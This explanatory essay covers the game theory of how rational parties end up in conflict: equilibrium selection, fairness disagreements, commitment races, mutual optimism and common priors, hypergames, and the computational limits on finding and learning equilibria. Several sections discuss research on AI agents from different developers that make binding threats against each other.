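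How often people know each other's conjectures is a separate question. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and knows what the statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. They do not want to make too much of this example. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, observes that nobody knows how players arrive at a common prior before they play. He also proves that two natural assumptions, that players know each other to be rational and know that everyone's beliefs will turn out correct, can contradict each other.

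Even players who meet all of Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions can end up in conflict. If each player in Chicken thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to yield, and both know this, their conjectures form an equilibrium. Yielding and standing firm then have the same expected payoff of 2, so both players may stand firm and collide.

Brandl and Brandt replace the knowledge assumptions with a milder one: a plausible move stays plausible when the players strike out the implausible ones. Together with rationality, this is enough to identify which moves belong to the equilibrium in almost all games where one player's gain is the other's loss, but not in coordination games. In their example, two players get 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Three solutions survive, and in one of them the players randomise and fail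 to match four times in nine, even though both would prefer to coordinate on the first option. Brandl and Brandt call the equilibrium the players reach "a matter of convention".

### Three fair answers to one game

Fair-minded players can clash too, although Chicken might suggest that clashes come from greed. Stastny and colleagues show this with a small game in which two people want to go to a concert together, but must choose between Bach and Stravinsky without knowing what the other has chosen.

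| Concert | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both concerts are equilibria and both are efficient. The players could also agree to toss a coin, which would give the row player an average of 3 and the column player 1.5. Three well-known principles of fairness each recommend something different:

| Principle | Bach | Stravinsky | Coin toss |
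|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| **Best result for the worse-off player** | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| **Highest product (Nash)** | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

The product rule comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. It selects the option that maximizes the product of the players' gains compared with having no agreement. Here, that option is tossing a fair coin to choose between the concerts.

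If the row player believes in maximising the total payoff and the column player believes in equality, they go to different concerts and get nothing. Self-interest could explain that result, because each has chosen the principle that suits it. But they also end up at different concerts if they swap principles, even though the row player then gives up its favourite concert for equality and the column player gives up its own for the higher total. Stastny and colleagues call this kind of difference over principles normative disagreement. They are concerned about companies separately training AI systems to negotiate for them, and later sections describe their experiments training such agents.

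The difficulty depends on the game. If the two concerts were worth 3, 2 and 2, 3, a fair coin toss would give each player 2.5 on average. This maximises the total and splits it equally, so it satisfies every impartial principle. Principles of fairness can also rule out bad proposals in lopsided games. When one equilibrium gives 15 and 10 and another gives 1 and 11, no impartial principle favours the second, which has a lower total, a wider gap and a worse result for the worse-off player. The difficulty remains in cases like the concert game, where several reasonable principles support different outcomes.

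The recommendations also depend on how the players compare their payoffs, and there is no natural common unit for two people's satisfaction. Writing the column player's payoffs on a scale twice as large would make the concerts worth 4, 2 and 2, 4. The totals would then be equal, and a coin toss would give each player 3, which all three principles would accept. Only the product rule gives the same answer on both scales. So two people who share a principle can still clash because they measure the stakes differently.

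### Ways of picking an equilibrium

Game theorists have proposed several ways players might arrive at the same equilibrium. Thomas Schelling's idea was the focal point, an outcome that stands out to both players for reasons the payoffs do not capture. In the 1950s he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange a place beforehand, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. Round numbers, precedents and equal splits can also serve as focal points.

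Stastny and colleagues point out that a symmetric game always has a symmetric equilibrium, which is a natural one for the players to aim for, while an asymmetric game may have no such natural choice. But the symmetric equilibrium can be inefficient. In Chicken without a shared signal, each player stands firm half the time, so they collide in a quarter of their meetings and average 2 each. Using a coin flip that both can see to decide who yields would raise this average to 2.5, but they would first have to agree to obey the coin. Focal points also depend on shared habits of thought. One party may find an even split of the money obvious, while the other finds it just as obvious to split the money in proportion to what each has invested.

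John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for criteria in the payoffs. Suppose that in the Stag Hunt a hare is worth 2 whatever the other player does, while a stag is still worth 3 to each if they hunt together and nothing to a lone hunter. Hunting stag together is payoff-dominant because it is better for both, but a player should choose stag only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Hunting hare is risk-dominant, meaning roughly that it is safer when a player has little idea what the other will do. In a game of this size, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by deviating alone. That product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare.

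In their 1988 book, Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the two criteria conflict. Harsanyi later changed his mind and favoured risk dominance, which suggests how hard it is to settle the matter by reason alone. Neither criterion helps with the conflicts considered here. In Chicken and the concert game, no equilibrium is better for both players. Risk dominance is also tied, with products of 1 and 1 in Chicken and of 4 × 1 and 2 × 2 in the concert game.

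Evolution could select the equilibrium instead. In evolutionary models, members of a large population meet in pairs, copy whatever has been working, and occasionally make mistakes. In 1993 Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Peyton Young, showed that when mistakes are rare, a population playing a simple coordination game ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium most of the time. In the Stag Hunt above, a population of stag hunters moves to hunting hare if just over a third of them switch by mistake, but more than two-thirds of hare hunters must switch to move the population back to stag. So evolution can select hunting hare, even though everyone would be better off hunting stag.

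In Chicken, a population that copies success moves towards a state in which half its members stand firm, and a quarter of meetings end in a collision. The biologist John Maynard Smith noted that a convention such as "the owner stands firm and the intruder yields" would prevent this. The convention fails when both sides think they are the owner, as they often do in territorial disputes. Evolution within separate populations also doesn't coordinate members of one with members of another. Drivers keep left in Britain and right in France, and either rule works until someone follows it in the other country.

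The most obvious remedy is for the players to talk first. If they only need to match each other's choices, talking solves the problem. It is less useful in Chicken, because each player wants the other to believe it will stand firm, and will say so whether or not it means to. Robert Aumann raised a similar doubt about the Stag Hunt. In the version in the first section, a player hunting hare gets 2 if the other hunts stag and only 1 if not, so even a player who intends to hunt hare has a reason to say "stag". Talk may still help if people tend to be honest or if it makes one outcome stand out, and experiments can test that. But talk alone does not settle who should give way, so parties look for ways to make their words binding.

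### Binding oneself first

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considers a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. A seller who knows this will not believe him if he says $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, she has to accept, so the buyer gains by restricting his own choices.

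The seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. In ordinary negotiations, Schelling found commitments that are harder to undo. Union leaders may stir up their members until the leaders would lose their jobs if they accepted a lower wage, and a government can send negotiators whose terms are fixed by law at a time when the legislature is not due to meet.

If both sides can bind themselves, whoever does so first has the advantage. Schelling imagines a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer final, so the first person to say it gets the better of the deal. Suppose instead that the two sides bargain by letter, and an offer becomes binding when its writer signs it. The buyer signs for $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is already in the post. Both would gain from a sale at any price in between, but neither can now agree to one. A negotiator who cannot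 receive messages can even have an advantage, since nobody can deter them.

Equilibrium analysis again gives little guidance. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) studies two players dividing €12. Each first commits to a minimum share without seeing the other's choice, and then one of them, the proposer, suggests a division. If the talks fail, the proposer gets €2 and the other player gets nothing. Every pair of commitments that adds up to exactly €12 and leaves the proposer at least €2 is an equilibrium.

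The proposer in this game has no reason to commit, though. It makes the final suggestion, so it can claim whatever the other player's commitment leaves, and committing would only add the risk of a clash. On this reasoning, the proposer should wait and the other player should claim €10. So when one side makes the final suggestion, the two sides may not race to commit. In the laboratory, however, both players tended to commit to about half.

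### When both sides commit

Vincent Crawford formally modeled Schelling's argument in 1982, and others later did the same. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's review, if backing down is a choice and both sides know what they would lose by it, commitments usually change only who gets what, and the outcome is efficient. Conflict becomes likely when chance instead determines whether a commitment holds.

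Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen identified such a case in 2008. In a simple version, two parties have $100 to divide. Before they talk, each can try to bind itself to accepting no less than $99, and each attempt succeeds half the time. If only one side is bound, the other takes the remaining $1. If neither is bound, they split the money evenly. If both are bound, they get nothing. The table shows what the row player gets on average.

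| | Other side waits | Other side tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | $50.00 | $25.50 |
| **Try to commit** | $74.50 | $37.50 |

Each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try. They average $37.50 each, instead of the $50 they would get if both waited, and they fight a quarter of the time. A more moderate pledge to accept no less than $50 would not help, because it never does better than waiting and does worse if the other side has committed to demanding more.

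If commitments were certain to hold, the same game would look like Chicken. A party that was sure the other would commit would wait and take $1, because committing too would leave it with nothing. Doubt that the other side's commitment will hold turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides commit. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, where committing has a small cost, this is the only outcome that survives when the players rule out bad strategies one after another. If each attempt to commit succeeds with probability q, the parties fight with probability q². Commitments are therefore most dangerous when they are reliable but imperfect. At a success rate of 90 per cent, the parties in the example would fight 81 per cent of the time.

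*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* summarises the result as showing that such clashes may be unavoidable when parties can attempt commitments only before they negotiate and the attempts may fail. In a later model, from *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random and parties can make new ones. Both sides begin with incompatible demands and hold out until one commitment lapses, so they reach a deal, but only after a delay. The terms are more equal when commitments wear off faster.

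### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that the pressure to commit first could lead very capable agents into disaster. He considers agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences. Such agents are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to threats they believe. Each therefore does better by committing before it learns what the others have done.

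If agent A can predict agent B's behaviour in detail and plans around it, B has in effect moved first, even if B has not acted yet. This gives each agent an incentive to commit before it has thought much about the others, although they would do better as a group if they learned more before committing.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems, A and B, each commit before they meet to punish anyone who bullies them. B considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's solution allows. A uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose they are dividing $100, of which A could use all but B could use only $50. Nash's solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about $67 and B about $33, which is two-thirds of each one's maximum. If A insists on $67 and B on $50, each thinks its own demand is fair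 and the other's is bullying, so both are committed to fighting.

One objection is that agents clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that they might make their commitments before they were that clever, because waiting to become wiser has disadvantages. He doesn't claim to be certain that the problem is serious.

Another reply is to resist unfair demands in a way that makes them unprofitable. Clifton lists as a possible remedy Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for parties with different standards of fairness. Suppose B thinks an even split of $10 is fair and A demands $6. B can accept with a probability slightly below five in six, so that A expects a little less than $5 and would have done better to ask for half. If A sincerely believes that $6 is fair, they still reach a deal about five times in six, whereas two rigid parties would never reach one. But the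 rule discourages large demands only from a party that has taken it into account. An opponent that committed to its demand earlier, hoping others would give in, will not change it.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, gives a more optimistic reply (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It argues that the parties are under no real time pressure, because each can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before looking at what the other has committed to. It also calls for proportionate punishments. In the post's example, each party claims 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other gets above 49 per cent, plus a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so together they lose 6 per cent of the pie. Under the same rule, however, two parties that each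 claimed 60 per cent would keep only 20 per cent each, so the scheme works well only if their ideas of fairness are already close.

The writer soon found a possibly fatal flaw. A careful party might decide to stand firm against everyone except opponents that had committed without foreseeing this exception. Giving in to those opponents would avoid a fight without encouraging them, since they would have committed anyway. But if careful parties reason like this, an opponent that commits early and without thinking gets what it demands, so parties again have a reason to race to commit first.

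Clifton suggests that parties could add a fallback to their commitments, so that if the commitments turn out to be incompatible, the parties bargain again to try to reconcile them. The fallback helps only if both parties have adopted it, and they might also make incompatible commitments about the further round of bargaining.

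## Parties with different beliefs about the same dispute

The players who collided in Chicken agreed about the game but misjudged each other's next move. Parties can also disagree about the dispute itself, for example about who would win a war, what a court would decide or whether a threat is a bluff. Political scientists call it mutual optimism when both sides expect to do so well by fighting that they cannot both be right.

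In the $100 dispute, no deal was possible when both sides felt sure of winning. For the general condition, suppose A puts its own chance of winning at p, and B puts B's own chance at r. A will settle only for more than p − cA, and B only for more than r − cB. They have 1 to share, so a settlement exists only if these two minimums add up to less than 1. That is the same as requiring:

p + r − 1 < cA + cB

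The left side is the excess optimism, the amount by which the two parties' confidence in winning adds up to more than 100 per cent. A settlement is possible only if this is smaller than the combined cost of fighting. In the example, war costs the parties $40 in total, so they can settle if their excess optimism is below 40 percentage points. If war cost them only $5 each, an excess of 10 points would be enough to rule out a deal.

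Mutual optimism can prevent a settlement even when one side thinks it will probably lose. In a dispute over $100 where fighting costs each side $20, A wants at least $75 if it puts its chance of winning at 95 per cent, and B wants at least $26 if it puts its own at 46 per cent. These demands total $101, so no division of the $100 satisfies both.

### Whether rational parties can disagree

Fearon considers three reasons why two states might hold such estimates. Their leaders may be carried away by emotion, for example by believing their own rhetoric about their soldiers' courage. Their analysts may reach different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. Finally, each state may know something the other does not.

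Fearon uses a strict definition of rationality from Harsanyi, under which two rational agents with the same information must hold the same beliefs. Only private information therefore counts as a rational explanation for different beliefs. Blainey is associated with the optimism theory, but his own explanation does not meet this standard, because he attributed optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact." Fearon finds it entirely plausible that analysts disagree because the problem is too hard for them, but he classes this as bounded rationality.

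Aumann concluded in 1976 that two rational parties who start from a common prior cannot have common knowledge that their estimates differ. Each party's estimate is evidence about what that party has seen, so a party that learns of a different estimate should revise its own.

Alastair Smith and Allan Stam rejected the common prior assumption in their 2004 article *Bargaining and the Nature of War*. They imagined two countries watching a new weapon being used in a war between others. Both see the same battles but may draw different conclusions about a war between themselves, because they have different ideas of how the world works. Smith and Stam treated these ideas as different priors and showed that war could result.

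Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, reply that a common prior already allows for this. An example adapted from theirs has six equally likely scenarios for a war, of which A wins only 1 and 2. Scenario 2 is the true one. A's training and advisers have narrowed the possibilities to 2, 5 and 6, while B's have narrowed them to 2, 3 and 5, so both give A a one in three chance of winning. Then both countries learn from the foreign war that scenario 3 is impossible, and this makes them disagree. A had already excluded scenario 3, so its estimate stays the same, but B is left with 2 and 5 and raises A's chances to one in two.

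Fey and Ramsay also object that different priors explain very little. If a country's world view comes from its education, culture and experience, then it comes from information, and they cite later work by Aumann to argue that it should be modeled with a common prior. If it comes from somewhere else, they want that source explained. Otherwise, they think, saying that nations fight because their priors differ is close to saying that they fight because they like to.

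The example shows that two countries with a common prior can disagree, but pooling what they knew would end the disagreement. Only scenarios 2 and 5 would then remain, and both would give A an even chance. Smith and Stam had in mind parties who would still disagree after sharing everything. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that differing priors are mathematically consistent. Their objection concerns what makes a good explanation, and it does not show that real parties, or artificial ones, start from the same probabilities.

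### An opponent's willingness to fight as evidence

Under a common prior, private information may not be enough to make optimism dangerous. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) begins with a bet between Alice and Bob. Each rolls a die and sees only their own number. They then say simultaneously whether they want to bet that their own roll is higher. If both do, the loser pays the winner 1, and each also pays a small fee.

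Alice and Bob might each accept the bet with a 4, 5 or 6, because those rolls are above average. But then a 4 can at best tie, so neither should bet with it. If both bet only with a 5 or a 6, a 5 can at best tie, so neither should bet with that either. If both bet only with a 6, they would tie and pay the fee for nothing. So nobody bets, however good their roll, because each player has to treat the other's willingness to bet as evidence of a high roll.

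Fey and Ramsay prove that the same holds for war under certain conditions. The sides must share a common prior, war must be costly, and either side must be able to prevent it by choosing a settlement. The terms of the settlement may depend on the facts, including secret ones, but not on how either side has behaved. Both sides must also know when war is coming.

War is then impossible. If it did happen in some situations, A would expect at least as much from fighting, after costs, as from settling in each of them, and therefore also on average across them. The same would be true of B. The two sides' real chances of winning total 1, and so do their shares of a settlement, so adding their average payoffs would imply that 1 minus the cost of war is at least 1, which cannot be true. The payoffs can be added this way only because both sides average with the same probabilities, so the proof needs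 the common prior.

The theorem also holds for leaders who ignore unwelcome news, or who draw no conclusion when an expected report does not arrive. It can fail if a leader rules out what is true. Fey and Ramsay show that any model with such errors in reasoning can be rewritten as one in which fully rational parties have different priors, and vice versa. They acknowledge that some pairs of priors lead to war.

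War also breaks out in the take-it-or-leave-it game from earlier, where A risks a large demand because B is probably weak. Fey and Ramsay do not count this as mutual optimism. When B refuses, A learns that B is strong and would now prefer to improve its offer, but the rules of the game do not allow it. They argue that if the two sides had a hot line, one of them would call with a proposal that the other would accept.

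### Who is able to prevent a war

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, trace Fey and Ramsay's theorem to the assumption that either side can impose peace alone. In their counterexample, both sides have complete information. Each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1, and war costs each 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement on offer gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. B would rather fight, and in a real crisis it could attack. In Fey and Ramsay's model it can't, because A can impose the settlement by choosing it, so peace doesn't depend on what either side believes.

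Slantchev and Tarar make a similar point about the hot line. Suppose A is content with the present division, B is not, and A can keep the talks going whenever B rejects an offer. They prove that every equilibrium of this game is peaceful and that the division never changes, although B would do better by fighting. In their view, A offers acceptable terms only when B can end the talks and fight.

A can also remain optimistic after a refusal. Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and B is equally likely to be weak, moderate or strong, with a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of winning.

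| A's offer to B | Who accepts | What A expects |
|---|---|---|
| **0.15** | Weak | 0.47 |
| **0.40** | Weak, moderate | 0.45 |
| **0.65** | All | 0.35 |

A offers 0.15. If B refuses, A knows that B is moderate or strong, with equal probability. If A unexpectedly got a second chance, it would offer 0.4 rather than the safe 0.65. Offering 0.4 gives A 0.375 on average, while offering 0.65 leaves it 0.35. So A would knowingly run a 50 per cent risk of war even after the refusal.

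Slantchev and Tarar also doubt that a crisis resembles a bet. If Alice has a high roll, she wants Bob to think it is low so that he will accept the bet. In a crisis, a state with a strong army wants its rival to know it, and a weak state has a reason to pretend to be strong. A show of willingness to fight may therefore be a bluff, so it does not as easily start the chain of inferences that stops Alice and Bob from betting.

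Part of this argument is over what it means for optimism to cause a war. Fey and Ramsay say they chose their assumptions to exclude every other cause, and they do not deny that private information leads to war in other ways. Slantchev and Tarar regard A's gamble on a low offer as the way optimism causes war. The results are compatible. Under a common prior, mutual optimism causes war only in combination with some feature of the bargaining, such as a demand that one side cannot withdraw in time.

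### Waiting for the other side to learn

Parties with different priors can disagree even when each knows exactly what the other believes. Economists have long suspected that parties who are openly optimistic about their own prospects take longer to agree. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) traces this idea to a two-period negotiation model by Landes and Posner from the early 1970s.

Suppose A and B are dividing a dollar that shrinks by 1 per cent with every round of delay. In each round, a mediator picks one of them to make an offer, and each believes it will be picked 80 per cent of the time. If the next round is the last, whoever is picked can take everything, since the other side gets nothing by refusing. Each therefore expects to get 80 per cent of the remaining 99 cents by waiting, or about 79 cents, and no offer today can give both of them that much.

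Yildiz (2003) showed that this argument depends on the deadline. If the talks can go on indefinitely and neither side ever changes its mind, whoever is picked to make the offer must leave the other side what it could expect from waiting. With the numbers above, that is 49.7 cents, which leaves 50.3 for the side making the offer. Being picked is then worth very little, so it hardly matters that both sides expect to be picked. Their claims add up to slightly less than a dollar, and they agree at once.

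When optimism persists on both sides, each side knows its opponent will be stubborn in every future round. It therefore cannot expect a large share of any agreement in the near future, even if it is sure that its own position is strong.

In the 2004 paper, the two sides can learn. Each now treats its 80 per cent as an estimate, which it holds as if it had already seen ten offers and made eight of them. If A makes the next five offers, B will raise its estimate of A's chances from 20 to 47 per cent and become easier to bargain with. A is confident and expects roughly this to happen. B is just as confident that A will be the one to change its estimate, so each thinks it worth waiting for the other to do so.

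In Yildiz's model, these numbers produce eleven rounds without agreement and a settlement in the twelfth, when about 90 cents of the dollar are left. Both sides know from the start which round they will settle in, but they disagree about what the terms will be, so they do not settle on those terms earlier. The delay is wasteful even according to their own optimistic beliefs.

The sides settle once their learning slows, long before they agree about their prospects. In round twelve their estimates of their own chances still add up to 129 per cent, down from 160 at the start. It would take more than 500 further rounds for their optimism to become too small to cause any delay by itself. If each side instead began as if it had already seen a hundred offers and made eighty of them, they would start out just as optimistic, but a few more offers would barely change their estimates. Neither would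 see any point in waiting, so they would agree immediately.

So in this model, optimism causes delay only when the parties also expect to learn, and the delay can be arbitrarily long if they are patient enough. Yildiz suggests that the Israeli–Palestinian talks had some of these features, since the two sides could disagree about how far the American mediators favoured each of them, and each new American proposal gave them evidence. The model explains why a settlement comes late, but it does not explain conflicts that do all their damage at once.

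### Misjudging what the target believes

A single threat can leave two parties with different beliefs about the same dispute. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) is about AI systems that different developers build and then release to act for them. In Clifton's example, one agent threatens another with serious harm unless the other hands over some resources. The target can't tell whether the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat or is bluffing.

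Suppose the target of a threat would lose 20 by yielding and 100 if the threat were carried out. The target does better by yielding only if it thinks the threat is more than 20 per cent likely to be real. It thinks the chance is 10 per cent, so it expects to lose 10 on average by refusing, and it refuses. The threatener believes the target puts the chance at 30 per cent, which would make the expected loss from refusing 30. It therefore expects the target to yield and binds itself to the threat. When the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst result for both.

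| What both agree the target believes | What happens |
|---|---|
| **10 per cent** | The threatener expects a refusal and makes no binding threat |
| **30 per cent** | The threatener makes the threat and the target yields |

If the threatener and target had a common prior, the two figures would be the same and the threat would never be carried out, though the target might still lose 20 to extortion.

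Neither agent in the example has reasoned incorrectly. The threatener knows whether its threat is real, and its only false belief is about what the target believes. It can't reliably correct that belief by asking, because a target that wants to discourage threats has a reason to say it doesn't believe them.

Agents may need matching starting probabilities as well as matching choices of equilibrium. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem. He sees no reason to expect AI systems from different developers to have matching priors unless the developers arrange it. Many priors are reasonable, and what an AI system "believes" may be a complicated property of a neural network that nobody chose directly.

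### Evidence that does not settle the matter

Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, gives a case in which agents cannot correct their priors by watching each other, however long they watch. It uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

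Suppose a responder refuses every offer of less than 20 per cent. It might resent unfair treatment, or it might want a reputation for toughness that will bring better offers later. In Clifton's model, each motive adds to the smallest offer the responder will accept, and only the total affects its behaviour. An observer has two theories. One attributes 15 of the 20 points to resentment and 5 to reputation, and the other reverses these figures. Both predict the same response to every offer, so watching more games will never change the observer's confidence in either theory.

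Now the observer has to make an offer itself, in a game that both sides know they will never repeat. The responder gains nothing from a reputation for refusing low offers, so only resentment can lead it to refuse. If resentment accounts for 15 points, the responder will refuse anything below 15 per cent. Suppose, though, that the observer began 90 per cent sure that resentment accounts for only 5 points. To the observer, offering slightly over 5 per cent then seems to be worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 per cent of the money, while offering slightly over 15 per cent seems to be worth 85 per cent. The observer makes the lower offer, the responder refuses, and both get nothing.

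The observer would have made the safer offer if it had considered the theories equally likely. The example therefore depends on a prior that is both strong and wrong, and Clifton says he chose it to produce a bad outcome. The observer could have told the theories apart by watching games known to be one-off, but in a serious conflict the relevant games may be rare or may never have happened. Opponents can also hide their motives. And an agent has more to work out about another agent than about most things, because the other's behaviour depends on its beliefs about everyone else.

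### Whether priors are the right way to put it

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned this framing in the comments on Clifton's 2020 post, which he was summarising for a newsletter. He agreed that the problems were hard, but saw both as cases of a more general problem: the best action depends on who your partner is, and you may not know. He worried that talk of priors and equilibria would encourage solutions that work only for ideal reasoners. He added that developers who could coordinate so fully that their agents knew all about each other might as well build a single agent. He also thought things should go fairly well if even one side understood the other. This is right in the threat example, because a threatener that knew about the 10 per cent would not have made the threat.

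Clifton had some sympathy with the worry about ideal reasoners, but he expected the formal approach to produce useful methods and reveal problems that would otherwise be easy to miss. Developers could also agree on a few critical features of their agents without merging them into one agent. Both men thought the formalism was useful for answering people who assume that enough Bayesian reasoning (updating probabilities correctly on evidence) would make the problem disappear.

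Shah also objected that if A has a complete set of beliefs about B, and B has one about A, then A's beliefs must include beliefs about A itself, which he thought was usually impossible. Michael Dennis, another commenter, answered that game theorists avoid this problem by giving all players beliefs about one shared list of possible worlds, each of which includes what every player remembers. The players must share the list, but they can assign different probabilities to the worlds on it. Clifton agreed that the standard approach avoids the problem by specifying a common prior, and pointed out that someone then has to choose the prior.

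### Playing different games

Clifton notes that agents might understand their situation as different games altogether, and cites P. G. Bennett's 1980 work on such cases, which Bennett called hypergames. A hypergame consists of one game for each party, describing the situation as that party sees it. The parties may differ over what everyone wants, what moves are available or who is taking part. Each party chooses a sensible move in its own game, but together the moves may produce an outcome that appears in none of the games.

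Parties can differ in more than their priors. If a party's model of the game leaves out one of its opponent's options, the party gives that option no probability and so cannot prepare for it. A threatener that misjudges the probability of a refusal has at least considered that its target might refuse.

Players in a hypergame may also never discover that they have misread each other. Suppose two neighbouring states can each arm or hold back, and both have the payoffs of the Stag Hunt from the first section, with holding back in the place of hunting stag. Both do best if neither arms. But each wrongly believes that the other has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and would get 5 by arming alone. Each therefore expects the other to arm no matter what, so both arm and get 1 instead of 3. A promise to hold back would not help, because a state with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs would make the same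 promise. However often they play, each sees the other arm as it predicted, so neither gets any evidence that it was wrong.

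## Limits on calculation and learning

Even two parties that see a dispute as the same game have to find a good equilibrium in it, which can take more computation or experience than they have. Most game theory sets this problem aside by assuming that players can reason without limit. A bounded agent has limited computation, memory or data, so it cannot always find its best strategy or form correct beliefs.

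### Finding any equilibrium

John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with a finite number of players and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. His proof gives no practical way to find one. One method is to guess which moves each player sometimes uses, then check whether any probabilities make those moves best replies to each other. The number of possible guesses grows from nine when two players have two moves each to more than a billion billion when they have thirty each.

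Computer scientists call a problem hard when they have good reason to think that any method of solving it will take impractically long on some large cases. They can rarely prove this, so they show instead that a fast method for the problem would also solve a family of others for which nobody has found one. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2005) showed this for finding an equilibrium in games with four or more players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two players.

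The family is called PPAD, and its problems always have a solution. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) attributes this to a combinatorial principle. Imagine a maze of one-way corridors in which each room has at most one way in and one way out. If you start in a room with no way in, you can never revisit a room, because no room you have visited has an unused way in, so you must eventually reach a dead end. But the route may pass through an astronomical number of rooms, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in every maze. Daskalakis and colleagues take their result as evidence that in some games the players would need prohibitively long to reach an equilibrium.

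### Finding a good one

Finding an equilibrium is not enough for the parties to a conflict, because it may be bad for both. Gilboa and Zemel showed in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives every player at least a given payoff is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as fitting a timetable to a list of constraints. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

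Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, show how a bad equilibrium can be obvious while a good one is hidden. They start with a logic puzzle, which we can picture as a treaty with many yes-or-no points and a list of conditions that the answers must satisfy. They turn the puzzle into a game in which each of two players can either play safe or name an answer to one of the points. The main payoffs are:

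- If both play safe, each gets 0.
- If both name answers that do not contradict each other, each gets 1.
- If their answers contradict each other, each loses 2.
- If one names an answer while the other plays safe, the first loses 2 and the second gets 1.

Further moves let a player profit if the other neglects one of the points or gives answers that break a condition, so the players can each get 1 in equilibrium only if their answers solve the whole puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the only equilibrium is for both to play safe. It is easy to see that playing safe is an equilibrium, but finding out whether a better one exists means solving the puzzle. A treaty with 60 points has more than a billion billion possible combinations of answers.

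These worst-case results imply that no method is likely to be fast for every large game, but they don't show how many real disputes resemble the hard games. Two people dividing $100 can easily find an even split. Fast methods exist for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and methods that are slow in the worst case often run quickly in practice. The good equilibrium in Conitzer and Sandholm's game is also fragile. A player who expects the other to name answers gets 1 either way, but playing safe avoids the risk of losing 2, so cautious players might play safe even if someone gave them the solution.

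Computational hardness seems most likely to matter in negotiations over many connected terms, where changing one clause affects the value of the others. The parties only need an agreement that is better than fighting, which may be much easier to find than the best possible one. But in Conitzer and Sandholm's game, any improvement on the bad equilibrium requires solving the whole puzzle.

### Learning to predict a learner

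Parties who cannot calculate an equilibrium might still learn to reach one by playing repeatedly. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that play comes to resemble an equilibrium if each player starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using, then updates their beliefs correctly and always plays the best strategy given those beliefs.

Nachbar (1996) explains in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* why this condition is hard to meet. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails in every round. Both gain 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't. Each thinks the other will do one of three things: always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin every time. The best response to these beliefs is to watch what the other does and copy it. But copying isn't one of the three strategies, so both players end up doing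 something that neither thought possible.

Nachbar notes that such players may fail to match forever. For example, suppose A starts with heads and B with tails. Each thinks the other will probably repeat its move, so in round 2 A switches to tails and B to heads. Each has now seen the other change, and concludes that the other is tossing a coin. Against a coin-tosser every move is equally good, so A may as well stay with tails and B with heads. They then lose 1 in every round, and however long this goes on, each believes that the other is repeating the same move by chance.

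Letting the players consider more strategies does not solve the problem. In the concert game, if A always goes to Bach, B can ruin A's plan by always going to Stravinsky, which is just as simple a strategy. If A considers this possible and can learn to predict it, A's best plan must include a response to it, which makes the plan more complicated. B could use an equally complicated plan, so A has to consider those plans too, and its best response to them is more complicated still. Nachbar proves that for a wide range of games, no set of strategies that treats the players and their moves even-handedly is both small enough to learn and large enough to contain the players' best responses. In the concert game, this is true however patient the players are. He claims only that learning might fail, not that it must or probably will.

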